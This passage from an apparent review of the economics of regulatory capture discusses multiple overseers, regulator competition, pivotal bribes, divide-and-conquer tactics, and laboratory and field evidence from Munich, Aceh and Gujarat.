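This can happen even when the agencies agree on everything. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard (2009) modeled legislators who all value the same government project and can each pay to audit the agency running it. Because each learns whatever the others find, they may audit less than they would all like. Better audits can make this worse. Suppose an inspection costs 2.4 instead of 3. Two agencies will now both inspect, because a second visit is worth 2.5, and together they catch 75% of violations. Then new equipment raises the success rate of each visit from 50% to 62%. A second visit is now worth only about 2.36, so one agency stops inspecting and the catch rate falls to 62%. Even counting the money saved on inspections, the two agencies together are slightly worse off than they were with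 the old equipment.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models agencies with their own policy preferences, which may clash with those of the politician who assigns the work. Extra agencies can help the politician when the agencies don't share her aims, but they help less if even one agency comes close to sharing them. Several agencies can also be less effective than one because of a collective-action problem. Extra agencies may also be unnecessary if the politician can take the job away from an agency that does it badly. Applied to capture, the model suggests duplicating oversight where every available agency leans towards the industry, and being wary of duplication where one agency already does the job well.

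The law professor William Buzbee extended the idea from single inspections to whole problems in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). He argued that when many governments and agencies could deal with a problem but none clearly has to, each has reason to leave it alone, and voters don't know whom to blame. Overlapping powers can therefore leave a gap in regulation.

Free riding also weakens the defence against bribery. If the accountant in the water-company example has stopped opening the books, the engineer has the only proof at all 50 companies where the pumps reveal the truth. The average cost of keeping the regulators honest rises from $32 to $40 per low-cost company, and the share of those companies they expose falls from 70% to 50%.

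A government can respond by rewarding each agency for the violations it finds itself. If an inspection costs 3, a bonus slightly above 1 is enough to get the second inspector to inspect. If the government pays only for violations that no other agency finds, the bonus must exceed 2. This kind of reward also kept the engineer and the accountant honest, so one payment might deter both laziness and bribery. Gailmard allows for something similar, since a politician who exposes waste gets credit with voters that colleagues don't share. The danger is that agencies paid per violation will pursue easy or trivial ones.

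Regulators who fail to coordinate may monitor too much. *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) models a firm that can work to cut its costs or pad them, for example by buying supplies at inflated prices from a company its manager owns. Regulators can look for the padding or set a cost target that leaves little room for it. Two regulators acting separately monitor the firm more than two who coordinate, because each expects monitoring to make it cheaper to push the firm towards efficiency. But regulators acting separately also set looser cost targets, and the firm puts less effort into cutting costs.

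Adding a regulator could increase or reduce padding. In Caro Burnett and Carrasco's main example, padding is higher than under a single regulator if the two regulators agree on how much to monitor but pay the firm separately, and lower if they decide both separately. Their model excludes bribery and assumes that two monitors are more likely to find evidence than one. It still gives a useful reason not to judge divided oversight by the number of inspections, since a firm can face more inspectors and easier targets at the same time.

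### Regulators who compete for firms

When firms can choose their regulator, regulators have a reason to please them. The best-known warning about this is Burns (1974), *Maintaining the Soundness of Our Banking System*, a speech the Federal Reserve chairman gave to American bankers after a year with the two largest bank failures in the country's history. Using an existing phrase, he said the system of bank supervision fostered "competition in laxity", with supervisors sometimes relaxing constraints and sometimes delaying corrective measures. He told the bankers he hardly needed to explain how agencies were played off against one another.

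Burns headed one of the competing agencies, so he had an interest in the matter. He also reported that banks' own capital and reserves had fallen from almost 9% of their assets at the end of 1960 to about 6.5% at the end of 1973, but he attributed the decline mainly to banks' very fast expansion. The figures therefore don't show how much competition between supervisors contributed.

In *Competition among Regulators and Credit Market Integration* (2006), the economists Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez modeled two countries whose banks compete in each other's markets. Regulators acting alone set lower standards than a joint regulator would, but a joint regulator has to apply a single standard to countries that may need different ones.

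A much simpler model shows the trade-off. Two regulators both think that banks should hold capital equal to 10% of their assets. Each regulator's loss from departing from 10% is half the square of the difference in percentage points, so a rule of 8% means a loss of 2. Each also gains 2 for every percentage point its rule is looser than its rival's, because banks move to it, and loses 2 for every point its rule is stricter. Whatever its rival does, each regulator does best by setting its rule at 8%. Both therefore choose 8%, so neither attracts banks from the other and both get less safety than they wanted.

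A merged regulator would set 10% and avoid the loss. But if one country's banks need 13% and the other's need 7%, a common standard of 10% is wrong by three points in each country, while competing regulators would be wrong by only two. With these numbers, merging is worthwhile only if each country's ideal is within two points of the common standard.

The calculation also assumes that regulators left alone would choose the right standard. In *The Dual Banking System* (1977), the law professor Kenneth Scott defended competition between state and federal bank regulators, arguing that a bank's freedom to change charters protects it from an overbearing regulator. Supervisors are blamed when banks fail but get little credit for sensible loans, so they may well be too strict. If both regulators in the example would choose 12% when 10% is best for the public, competition of the same strength brings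 them to exactly 10%. Burns conceded something similar, saying that competition may for a time have usefully loosened overcautious restrictions.

Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey (1988) also saw merit in regulatory competition, but they called competition between American bank regulators a myth, because federal law had left state and national banks with much the same rules. If they were right, both sides had exaggerated its effects, because a bank that can't escape a rule by changing its charter gains little protection from the choice, and its regulator has little reason to loosen the rule to keep the bank.

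Competition between regulators is more dangerous in deposit banking than in company listings because of who bears the losses when a regulator is lax. Li's survey of regulatory competition cites John Coffee's argument that companies that list on a foreign exchange with tougher disclosure rules give small shareholders more protection, and that governments should encourage this. Investors can pay more for such shares, so a company may gain by choosing the stricter regime. Insured depositors, however, have little reason to care who supervises their bank, so a bank that finds a lenient supervisor keeps the benefit and leaves much of the risk with the insurance fund.

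Evidence on profits can't settle whether competition among regulators weakens oversight. Li also cites Michael McShane and colleagues, who found that from 1999 to 2003, American life and health insurers made higher profits where measures of regulatory competition were higher. Lax regulation would produce this pattern, but so would dropping pointless and expensive rules. Studies of banks that switch supervisors can get closer to an answer because researchers can see what happens to the banks afterwards.

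### Honest mistakes

Even honest and diligent regulators make mistakes, and a second opinion can make their decisions worse. Sah and Stiglitz's comparison of two approval rules shows when this happens. The table assumes that each official wrongly approves 20% of bad projects and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. α is the expected loss from approving every bad project, divided by the expected gain from approving every good one. The last three columns give the value of each arrangement, where 1 is the value of perfect decisions.

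| Who decides | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 80% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Both must approve | 64% | 4% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Either may approve | 96% | 36% | 0.89 | 0.60 | −0.84 |

When α is 5, requiring two officials to approve turns a loss into a gain, while letting either official approve alone makes the loss four times as large. When α is 0.2, requiring both approvals is worse than having one official. Adding a regulator under the wrong rule is therefore worse than adding none, even if the new regulator costs nothing.

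Officials seldom make both kinds of mistake equally often. If p₁ is the chance of approving a bad project and p₂ the chance of rejecting a good one, requiring both approvals is better when

α > p₂(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₁)].

The threshold is still 1 when the two error rates are equal. If a regulator leans towards the industry, approving 40% of bad projects and rejecting only 5% of good ones, the threshold drops to about 0.2, so a second signature is worth having even when bad projects are a fairly minor danger. For timid officials who approve 10% of bad projects and reject 20% of good ones, it rises to about 1.8. The formula depends on the two officials erring independently, which is doubtful if the same industry has influenced both.

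Laffont drew a different lesson for poor countries, where he expected officials to make more mistakes of both kinds. If officials reject good projects half as often as they approve bad ones, raising the chance of approving a bad project (p₁) from 20% to 40% lifts the threshold from 0.56 to 0.67, which slightly favours letting either official approve a project alone. He cautioned that the result might not hold in other models. He also pointed out that a government that appoints only one decision-maker may be able to choose that person more carefully.

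For penalties, the effects of the two rules are reversed. Suppose each of two agencies misjudges guilty and innocent firms alike 20% of the time. If either can punish a firm alone, a guilty firm escapes only 4% of the time, but an innocent one is punished 36% of the time. If both must agree, those figures swap. Letting any one agency punish protects best against capture, but it also punishes many more innocent firms.

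### Coordination and independence

Many of these problems would shrink if the regulators worked together. Two inspectors could agree that both will go, and two bank supervisors could agree to stay at 10%. Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue for coordination more generally in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*. They begin with President Obama's complaint that one department looks after salmon in fresh water and another in salt water, but they don't think merging agencies would solve the problem, because Congress has so many reasons to divide authority. They would rather have the president push agencies to consult each other, sign agreements about who does what, and write some rules jointly. They expect this to save money and improve expertise while keeping some of the useful rivalry between agencies.

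Regulators who share their findings can also coordinate their demands for bribes, which eliminated the entire saving from separation in the water-company example. Coordination can also put agencies that used to answer to different people under a common superior. However, Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that coordination required by statute may leave agencies more insulated from the president.

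How much independence agencies lose depends on how they coordinate. An agreement that gives each agency its own territory avoids duplicate visits, but leaves a firm with only one agency to win over in each territory. If one agency needs another's consent to issue a permit, a firm has to win over both, where previously either could have approved it. A jointly written rule gives lobbyists one negotiation to influence where there might have been two, but the agencies can still enforce the rule separately.

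Camacho and Glicksman (2014), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, argue that reformers confuse three separate choices: whether to centralize authority, whether to let agencies' powers overlap, and whether to make agencies coordinate. They point out that Obama's 2012 plan to merge six business and trade agencies was meant to reduce overlap and improve coordination, but the new department's divisions would still have had overlapping responsibilities. They also think the best choice can differ by function, so a government might centralize statistics gathering and leave separate agencies to run the programmes that use the statistics.

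Regulators could preserve most of the protection against capture by coordinating on some tasks and working separately on others. Bank supervisors could agree on a capital standard, so that they aren't tempted to undercut each other, and still examine banks separately. Inspectors could share a timetable, so that each knows the other will inspect, without sharing what they find. If both have to file their findings with the government before they compare notes, neither can be sure that a problem it hides won't be reported by the other.

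## Models of one briber facing several overseers

In the models so far, a firm makes its side deals separately. A firm that coordinates them can do better, because it can make its promise to one overseer depend on what the others do, or use its deals with some overseers to weaken the rest. Bribing several overseers may then cost less than bribing one, unless each of them can stop the firm alone.

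### Bribes that the firm never has to pay

Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that an outsider can control a committee at almost no cost even when every member dislikes the outcome. Suppose three overseers decide by majority vote whether a chemical plant may skip a safety upgrade. If they allow it, each overseer suffers a loss worth $10, perhaps in reputation or regret. The plant's owner promises each overseer $11 for a favourable vote if the other two split, which makes that vote decisive, and 10 cents for a favourable vote otherwise. Dal Bó calls these offers pivotal bribes.

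| How the other two vote | Overseer votes against the firm | Overseer votes for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both against | $0 | $0.10 |
| One for, one against | $0 | $11 − $10 = $1 |
| Both for | −$10 | −$9.90 |

In every row, voting for the firm leaves an overseer better off, whatever the others do. All three therefore vote for the firm, so no vote is decisive, and the firm spends 30 cents on a decision that costs the overseers a combined $30. A single overseer with the same preferences would have required more than $10.

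The firm's scheme works even if the overseers understand it. They can meet beforehand and agree to vote against the firm, but each still gains by breaking the agreement. The firm would buy this decision even if skipping the upgrade saved it only $1.

Dal Bó offers the result as one explanation of why interest groups seem to get political favours so cheaply. He cites American figures in which the benefits to certain groups were around 10,000 times what they had spent. These figures are weak evidence that anyone uses pivotal bribes, because they would look the same if the spending had little to do with the favours.

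### When every overseer is decisive

The trick fails under a unanimity rule. Any overseer can block the firm, so when all three vote in its favour, every vote is decisive. The firm has to pay each of them more than $10, or just over $30 in total.

If any overseer can publish the finding, the firm needs all three to stay silent, just as it needs all three votes under a unanimity rule. When two stay silent, the third still decides whether the finding comes out, so the firm must again pay all three in full.

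The opposite extreme is a licence that any one agency can grant. With two agencies, the firm promises to pay each one $11 if that agency is the only one to approve. Both then approve, so the firm pays neither of them.

Majority rule looks much safer when a firm tries to bribe each overseer separately. If each attempt has the earlier 0.2 chance of success, the firm captures a majority of three about 10% of the time, half the risk with a single overseer. A majority of three offers almost no protection against pivotal bribes.

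One incorruptible member can restore some of the committee's protection against capture. If one of three members always votes against the firm, the firm needs both of the others and has to pay them about $20. In a committee of five, one honest member isn't enough, because the firm needs only three of the remaining four. Requiring four votes out of five would make all four of those members decisive again.

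### What the firm has to know and promise

In the 2007 published version of the paper, Dal Bó describes a key condition, which is that the firm can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. To do this, the firm must see how everyone voted. Under a secret ballot, it learns only the result. It can still promise two overseers just over $10 each if the decision goes its way, so capture costs about $20. Capture costs the same if the firm can see the votes but can make only simple offers, such as a fixed sum for a favourable vote.

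Simple offers can be cheaper when nobody else knows exactly how much each overseer dislikes the outcome. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) models a committee in which each member's loss is private. If a committee has three members and each one's loss is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $20, a firm that bribes only two must offer each of them $20, or $40 in total, to be certain of winning. If it makes an offer to all three, about $5.93 each is enough, or less than $18 in total. The third offer makes each member's vote less likely to decide the outcome, so members worry less about the effect of voting for the firm. Bribing a lone overseer would cost $20 under the same conditions. However, the offers in this model are public, which fits a government courting legislators better than a firm bribing inspectors.

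The overseers also have to believe the firm will pay. No court will enforce a bribe, and a firm that already has its decision has little reason to pay. Dal Bó thinks overseers would naturally believe a large company that deals with one legislature after another and wants a reputation for keeping its word. A promise can work even if they doubt it. An overseer who thinks the firm has only an even chance of paying will want $22 instead of $11, and the firm can promise $22 just as easily because it doesn't expect to pay either sum. Doubt protects the committee only if overseers also find bigger promises harder to believe.

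The overseers in the basic model care about the decision but not about how they vote. Real officials may mind voting for the firm even when their vote changes nothing, because it troubles their conscience or somebody will hold it against them. Named votes and signed inspection reports make them mind more. If each overseer minds voting for the firm as much as losing $4, the firm has to pay all three about $4, so the price rises from 30 cents to $12. If the figure is $30, the firm's cheapest plan is to pay two overseers $40 each.

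Public voting makes officials answer for their votes, but it also lets the firm see which votes were decisive. Dal Bó compares public and secret votes when the penalty for a bad decision is losing office. If the office is worth $4 to each member, capture costs about $28 under secret voting, because the public blames the whole committee, and only $12 under public voting. If the office is worth $30, capture costs $80 either way, and public voting has the advantage of letting voters remove the corrupt members and keep the honest ones. He advises keeping votes secret unless the people holding members to account are both powerful and well informed.

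Overseers could defeat pivotal bribes by signing an enforceable contract under which anyone who votes for the firm pays the others a penalty. Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties do something like this for legislators. Coordination can therefore be a defence here, although it made keeping two regulators honest more expensive in Laffont and Meleu's model. But overseers who can make binding contracts with each other can also agree to sell the decision jointly for as much as it is worth to the firm.

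A committee could instead be allowed to switch to unanimity after hearing the firm's offers. If any one member can force the switch, the firm has to pay everyone in full, but this also gives every member a veto. If all the members must agree to switch, the firm can pay one of them $10 to refuse.

### Divide and conquer

A firm may not need such elaborate promises if each deal weakens the overseers who have not yet made one. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) analyses this kind of bargaining in general. In one example, a monopolist asks customers to sign contracts not to buy from anyone else. Each signature makes a rival less likely to enter the market, which hurts the customers who haven't signed. The monopolist gains by making refusal worse, even if the contracts leave everyone taken together poorer.

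Agencies that need each other's help are in a similar position. Suppose three agencies are considering a joint lawsuit against a firm. Taking part is worth $10 to each agency if all three go ahead and $4 if only two do, and an agency that sues alone gets nothing. The firm can offer one agency just over $10 to drop out, which that agency will accept whatever the others do. A second agency, knowing this, expects at most $4 from suing, so it will accept slightly more than that to drop out. The third would be suing alone, so it will accept a token sum. The firm spends about $14 to stop a lawsuit worth $30 to the three agencies together. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan works out the best order of approach for a broad class of such problems.

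Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, studied a similar situation in which each person's prospects without a deal depend on how many others also have no deal. If the briber can approach each person only once, it makes several good offers at the same time, then much worse offers to the rest, one by one. If it can return to people who have refused, they may be able to delay it, but not forever.

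Chen and Zápal (2019), in *Sequential Vote Buying*, found that approaching a committee one member at a time can be almost as cheap as using pivotal bribes, although no payment depends on how anyone else votes. Suppose the firm needs two of three overseers, each of whom loses $10 if it succeeds, and pays in advance. If success is worth $25 to the firm, it could afford to pay the other two $10 each after a refusal from the first. The first overseer therefore expects the firm to win anyway and accepts a token sum. So does the second, because the firm could still turn to the third. If success is worth only $15, a refusal by the first overseer would end the attempt, since the other two would cost $20. The firm therefore has to pay the first overseer $10, after which either of the others will accept almost nothing, and it spends more in total than it would if success were worth $25.

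This result holds only if the overseers are patient and can see what deals the firm has already made. The payments don't have to be money. In Chen and Zápal's example, President Lyndon Johnson won Congressman Charles Halleck's support for the Civil Rights Act by offering a NASA research facility at Purdue University, in Halleck's home state.

Bribes are usually secret, which makes it harder for a firm to divide and conquer, because an agency that can't see the other deals may not believe that the other agencies have taken bribes. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer 2016) found that dividing and conquering customers fails if they can't see each other's offers and don't infer too much from a surprising one. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer 2017) extended the point to other kinds of contract. Pivotal bribes avoid the problem because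 each overseer does best to vote for the firm whatever the others have agreed to.

A briber can also just claim to have won over the other overseers. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* mentions testimony suggesting that the union leader Jimmy Hoffa tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. The briber pays nothing to make this claim, and a juror can't easily check it.

Divide and conquer works best when an overseer who refuses the bribe can achieve little alone. In the lawsuit example, if each agency could sue successfully by itself and gain $10 whatever the others did, the firm would have to pay each of the three agencies the full $10.

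### Rewards for exposing a colleague

Governments can also use the briber's method against it by making each overseer's pay depend on what the others report. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) consider two inspectors who both see the truth about a firm. If their reports agree, neither is rewarded or punished. If their reports disagree, the honest inspector can produce proof and is rewarded, while the other is punished.

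Suppose the firm would pay up to $100 to hide the truth. It needs both inspectors to cooperate, so it can offer each $50. The government sets both the reward and the punishment at $60.

| | Colleague reports honestly | Colleague takes the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector reports honestly | $0 | $60 |
| Inspector takes the bribe | $50 − $60 = −$10 | $50 |

In both columns, an inspector does better by reporting honestly. To change this, the firm would have to offer each inspector more than $60, and the total would exceed what the secret is worth. Both inspectors therefore report honestly, so the government never pays the reward. But it can't set the reward above $100, or the firm and one inspector could stage an exposure and share the profit.

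Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge that collusion becomes more likely if the inspectors can talk to each other or if the same situation recurs. Their scheme is therefore better suited to a large inspectorate that can pair inspectors who don't know each other than to two agencies that have examined the same bank together for years.

They thought the main obstacle was the cost of sending two inspectors everywhere. A government might save money by sending the second inspector only some of the times that the first reports nothing wrong. But a heavier punishment can't make up for the missing visits if the inspectors never know who went first, or if they always know. When each expects the other to take the bribe, both can take it without fear of being exposed.

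Their solution is for the government to tell the second inspector only sometimes that a colleague has already visited, and never to let the firm know whether it has done so. An inspector who is told also knows that the colleague took a bribe. Exposing it will certainly earn the reward, so the inspector will demand at least that much from the firm. Suppose the government sends a second inspector half the time and tells that inspector about the first visit half the time. With a secret worth $100 and a reward of $90, a punishment worth more than $210 is enough to rule out collusion. They suggest the scheme for the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, because confidentiality law makes it almost impossible for outsiders to investigate misconduct there.

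Assigning overseers at random can also help by forcing a firm that wants to arrange bribes before the draw to approach more people. If a board of three will be drawn from a pool of nine, the firm may have to make promises to all nine. Pivotal bribes make those promises cheap, but every approach risks exposure. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that at least one does rises from 14% with three approaches to 37% with nine. This advantage disappears if the firm learns who was chosen while it still has time to approach them.

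Some of these defences conflict. A government has to know who reported what to reward an honest inspector, and a secret ballot hides that. Secret ballots work better for boards that vote on matters of judgement, and signed reports work better for inspectors who can prove what they found.

### The common superior

A firm that faces three overseers may find it cheaper to bribe the person they all answer to. Dal Bó doesn't model such a person, but this follows from his point that a lone decision-maker wants compensation only for his or her own loss. Suppose any of three agencies can publish a damaging finding, and each would lose $10 from a cover-up, so the firm would have to pay $30 to silence them all. If a minister who would also lose $10 can order all three to drop the matter, the firm can pay the minister $10 instead, and the agencies get nothing for their losses.

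The minister might accept an even smaller bribe, since a minister is far from the inspection, may feel little responsibility for it, and may have left office before anything goes wrong. But the minister might demand a much larger bribe if the public would blame him or her for the whole disaster.

The saving depends on how well the minister can enforce the order. Suppose officials who publish anyway face a penalty worth $6, such as a blocked promotion. Staying silent would cost them $10, so they will still publish unless the firm pays each of them $4. The firm then pays $22 in total, including $10 to the minister. If the minister can dismiss the officials and they value their jobs at more than $10, the total falls back to $10. Secure tenure and legal protection for officials who disclose wrongdoing therefore raise the price of capture even when the agencies share a superior.

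A superior can also act as the briber, using promotions and budgets as rewards. These rewards are lawful, credible to officials, and funded by taxpayers. Dal Bó notes that a government's executive may be much better placed than ordinary interest groups to influence a legislature. The executive can promise public works to a member's constituents, who may then forgive a vote they would otherwise have punished.

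A superior who can force an approval or silence a finding increases the risk of capture, but one who can only refuse permission makes bribery more expensive. If a minister must confirm every exemption that a three-member board grants, a firm that could have bribed the board for 30 cents also has to pay the minister $10.

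## Laboratory and field experiments with more than one official

If a firm needs every overseer's cooperation, each additional overseer should make capture harder. The four-eyes principle applies this idea on the smallest scale by requiring two people to approve a decision. Bodies such as Transparency International and the OECD routinely list it as an anti-corruption measure, but in two laboratory experiments it led to more corruption. Field studies in Indonesia and India are more informative about working officials, although neither compared one regulator with two.

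### Two officials who must agree

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran a bribery game with 192 participants in Munich. Each played a briber or an official for ten rounds with the same partners. In each round the briber had 12 units, each worth 5 euro cents, and could send any number as a bribe. The experimenter tripled any bribe an official accepted, on the grounds that money means more to a poor official than to a rich firm. An official who accepted could do the briber a favour, which gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. The official could also keep the bribe and do nothing, which cost the public only 4. The public's loss fell either on other people in the room or on a donation to Doctors without Borders.

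A selfish official would take the money and do nothing, and a briber who expected this would not pay, so any completed deal depended on trust.

In some sessions one official decided alone, while in others two officials decided together and either could block the deal. If their first votes differed, they saw each other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages before a final vote. If that vote was also split, the honest choice stood.

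| Who decided | Deals completed | Average bribe sent |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 25% | 3.2 units |
| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% | 3.6 units |
| Two officials who split the tripled bribe | 42% | 4.2 units |

If each official had independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, both would have agreed to only about 6%. The last row is the more realistic test, because in the row above it the briber pays nothing extra for the second official. An official who had to split the bribe was offered about 6 units on average, compared with more than 9 for one who decided alone, yet the pairs completed more deals. The differences are statistically significant, but they come from only 28 pairs of officials, so their exact size is uncertain.

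### Why the veto failed

In their first votes, officials with a partner favoured about 40% of deals, while officials working alone completed 25%. Bigger bribes and conversations in earlier rounds may both have contributed to this difference. Both partners voted yes at once in 22% to 24% of cases, about the rate for single officials, so the additional deals came mostly from pairs in which at least one official first refused and later agreed.

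When the officials' first votes differed, the deal still went ahead 73% of the time if each official received the full bribe and 53% if they split it. Schikora classified 56% of the 132 statements that the officials sent each other as arguing for whatever would bring in the most money over the remaining rounds. Usually that meant doing the favour so that the bribes would continue, but sometimes it meant refusing once to get a larger bribe next time. Only 12% mentioned the harm to other people. When someone did raise it, an argument for cooperating with the briber followed in more than three-quarters of cases, and 82% of those conversations ended in a deal.

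Pairs were also more predictable for the briber. They tended to turn down small bribes and were more likely than single officials to return the favour for large ones. This complicates the comparison, because deals sometimes failed when an official kept the bribe and did nothing in return. The second official partly made bribery more reliable for the briber, which would matter less to a firm that could pay after it got what it wanted.

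The game also left out the features that make a second overseer useful in the theoretical models. Both officials knew the same things, neither could report the other, and an official who refused gave up a share of the bribe and got little in return. The two officials were much like the engineer and the accountant in Laffont and Meleu's model when those two can coordinate, in which case separating them saves nothing.

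Frank, Li and colleagues found a similar effect in China and Germany. In both countries, groups were more corrupt than individuals, whether they were offering bribes or taking them (*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, 2015). The replication data (Li, Bühren and Frank, *Converted data*, 2015) cover 504 students at the universities of Kassel and Nankai. German women were the one exception, as they were less corrupt in groups than alone. The most corrupt groups were all-male in Germany and mixed in China. These differences are less reliable than the overall result because there were so many subgroups to compare.

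Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, found that adding a second person on the briber's side made no difference when the parties met once, but reduced bribes when they met repeatedly. This conflicts with Frank and colleagues' finding that groups of bribers were more corrupt than individuals. It doesn't contradict Schikora, since two people deciding whether to pay a bribe face a different choice from two people deciding whether to reciprocate one.

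It isn't clear how much of the harm comes from letting officials talk. Schikora didn't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of deciding jointly. In a student seminar paper, *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) compared pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate with pairs who couldn't. The paper found no significant difference, but the test was small and could easily have missed a real effect. In *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, Lambsdorff uses the four-eyes principle as one of six examples in a discussion of anti-corruption measures that can be expensive, useless or even harmful.

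These experiments show that a veto helps only if the person who holds it will use it. We can't treat two people who have to reach a joint decision as independent safeguards. But we can't use the results to estimate how often a pair of bank examiners would take a bribe, because the stakes in Munich were a few euros, the instructions never mentioned bribery, and nobody could lose a job or go to prison.

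### Officials who compete for applicants

An official may also demand a bribe for something the applicant is entitled to, such as a driving licence. *Corruption and competition among bureaucrats* (Ryvkin and Serra, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which bribe demands fell significantly when officials competed to provide the same service. Demands fell both when an applicant and an official met once and when they met repeatedly, as they would for the yearly renewal of a building permit. An earlier version, *Does competition among public officials reduce corruption?* (Ryvkin and Serra, 2013), presents the experiment as a test of overlapping jurisdictions.

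Ryvkin and Serra also let some officials talk before setting their prices. This made competition less effective, but the officials couldn't keep their prices high in the long run. Here an official who breaks an agreement to keep prices high can win the applicant's business, whereas an official in Munich who didn't go along with the others only lost money.

The result supports Shleifer and Vishny's case for competition between officials who issue lawful permits, but not between regulators who enforce safety rules.

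### Checkpoints on the road to Aceh

For *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009), surveyors rode with Indonesian truck drivers on 304 trips to and from the province of Aceh. Between November 2005 and July 2006, they recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station attendants. Drivers paid about $40 a trip on average, or 13% of the trip's cost.

This is a natural experiment rather than a randomized one, because a peace agreement led to the removal of many checkpoints for reasons unrelated to trucking. After the agreement ended a 30-year civil war in August 2005, the government withdrew 31,690 of the 55,480 soldiers and police in Aceh. It withdrew none from the neighbouring province of North Sumatra, which the same roads cross. On the road between the towns of Meulaboh and Medan, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell from about 31 a trip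 to between two and three, while the number in North Sumatra stayed at about 12. Olken and Barron could therefore observe how the officers who stayed at their posts changed the bribes they charged as other bribe-takers left.

Officers in North Sumatra charged more as the number of checkpoints on the whole route fell. For small changes, a 10% fall raised the average payment at each North Sumatran checkpoint by about 5% to 8%. Estimates are in the same range when the comparison is a second road where most of the Aceh checkpoints had gone before the survey began.

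If the remaining officers had ignored the others' absence, their prices wouldn't have changed. If a single boss had set every price to earn as much as possible, each price would have risen by just enough to keep a driver's total bill the same. Officers who set their own prices should raise them by an amount between these two. Most of the estimates can't rule out that a single boss set the prices, but a separate comparison of districts within Aceh suggests that the officers acted independently.

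Drivers saved money when the checkpoints closed, but less than the number of closures would suggest. Olken and Barron estimate that an 80% fall in checkpoints cut payments at checkpoints by only 51%. The 80% figure is shaky because its starting count of 90 checkpoints comes from interviews with drivers, who usually can't remember how many there were. The surveyors' own counts on the Meulaboh road fell from about 42 to 15. Combined with the range of price responses above, those counts imply that payments fell by 20% to 38%.

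With more bribe-takers, drivers thus paid more in total but less to each one, as the theory of independent bribe-takers predicts. But most of these payments were tolls that bought the driver only permission to continue. An officer mentioned a violation in only 21 of 5,387 checkpoint payments. Each additional officer visible at a checkpoint raised the payment by about 5%, so the presence of colleagues didn't restrain the officers.

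Payments on the Meulaboh road rose by about 16% between the beginning and end of a journey, in both directions. A driver who has already paid at 30 checkpoints has more to lose at the last one than at the first. The other road showed no clear pattern, perhaps because it passes through several cities where a truck might be stopping. A firm that needs a series of approvals could face the same problem, with the last overseer able to demand the most.

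The weigh stations come closer to regulatory capture. Each road had two, and attendants at either were supposed to ticket an overloaded truck and make it unload. In the survey, 84% of trucks were more than 5% over the weight limit and 42% were more than 50% over, but only 3% of the overweight trucks got a ticket. The rest paid bribes, and weigh-station payments averaged about $9 a trip. Bribing both stations was so cheap that the second offered little protection. The number of stations didn't change during the survey, so there is no way to know whether a single station would have done even worse.

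The sample came from trucking companies that agreed to take part, and it excluded empty trucks and aid convoys. Drivers knew the surveyors were watching, but they kept whatever was left of a fixed travel allowance, so they had good reason to pay as little as possible.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

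Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely the two sets of readings matched. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

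To measure how honest the old system was, the colleges also checked some of the plants that had stayed in it. For particulates, meaning soot and dust in the air, the results were:

| Old-system plants | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

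Plants under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their emissions averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those plants had the most to fear from honest reports, since the regulator seldom cut off a plant's electricity unless its pollution was many times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 a plant and the benefit at $7,300.

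### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the new system was subject to all of its parts, so the random assignment identifies only their combined effect. The limited evidence on the separate parts comes from timing and from auditors who worked under both systems.

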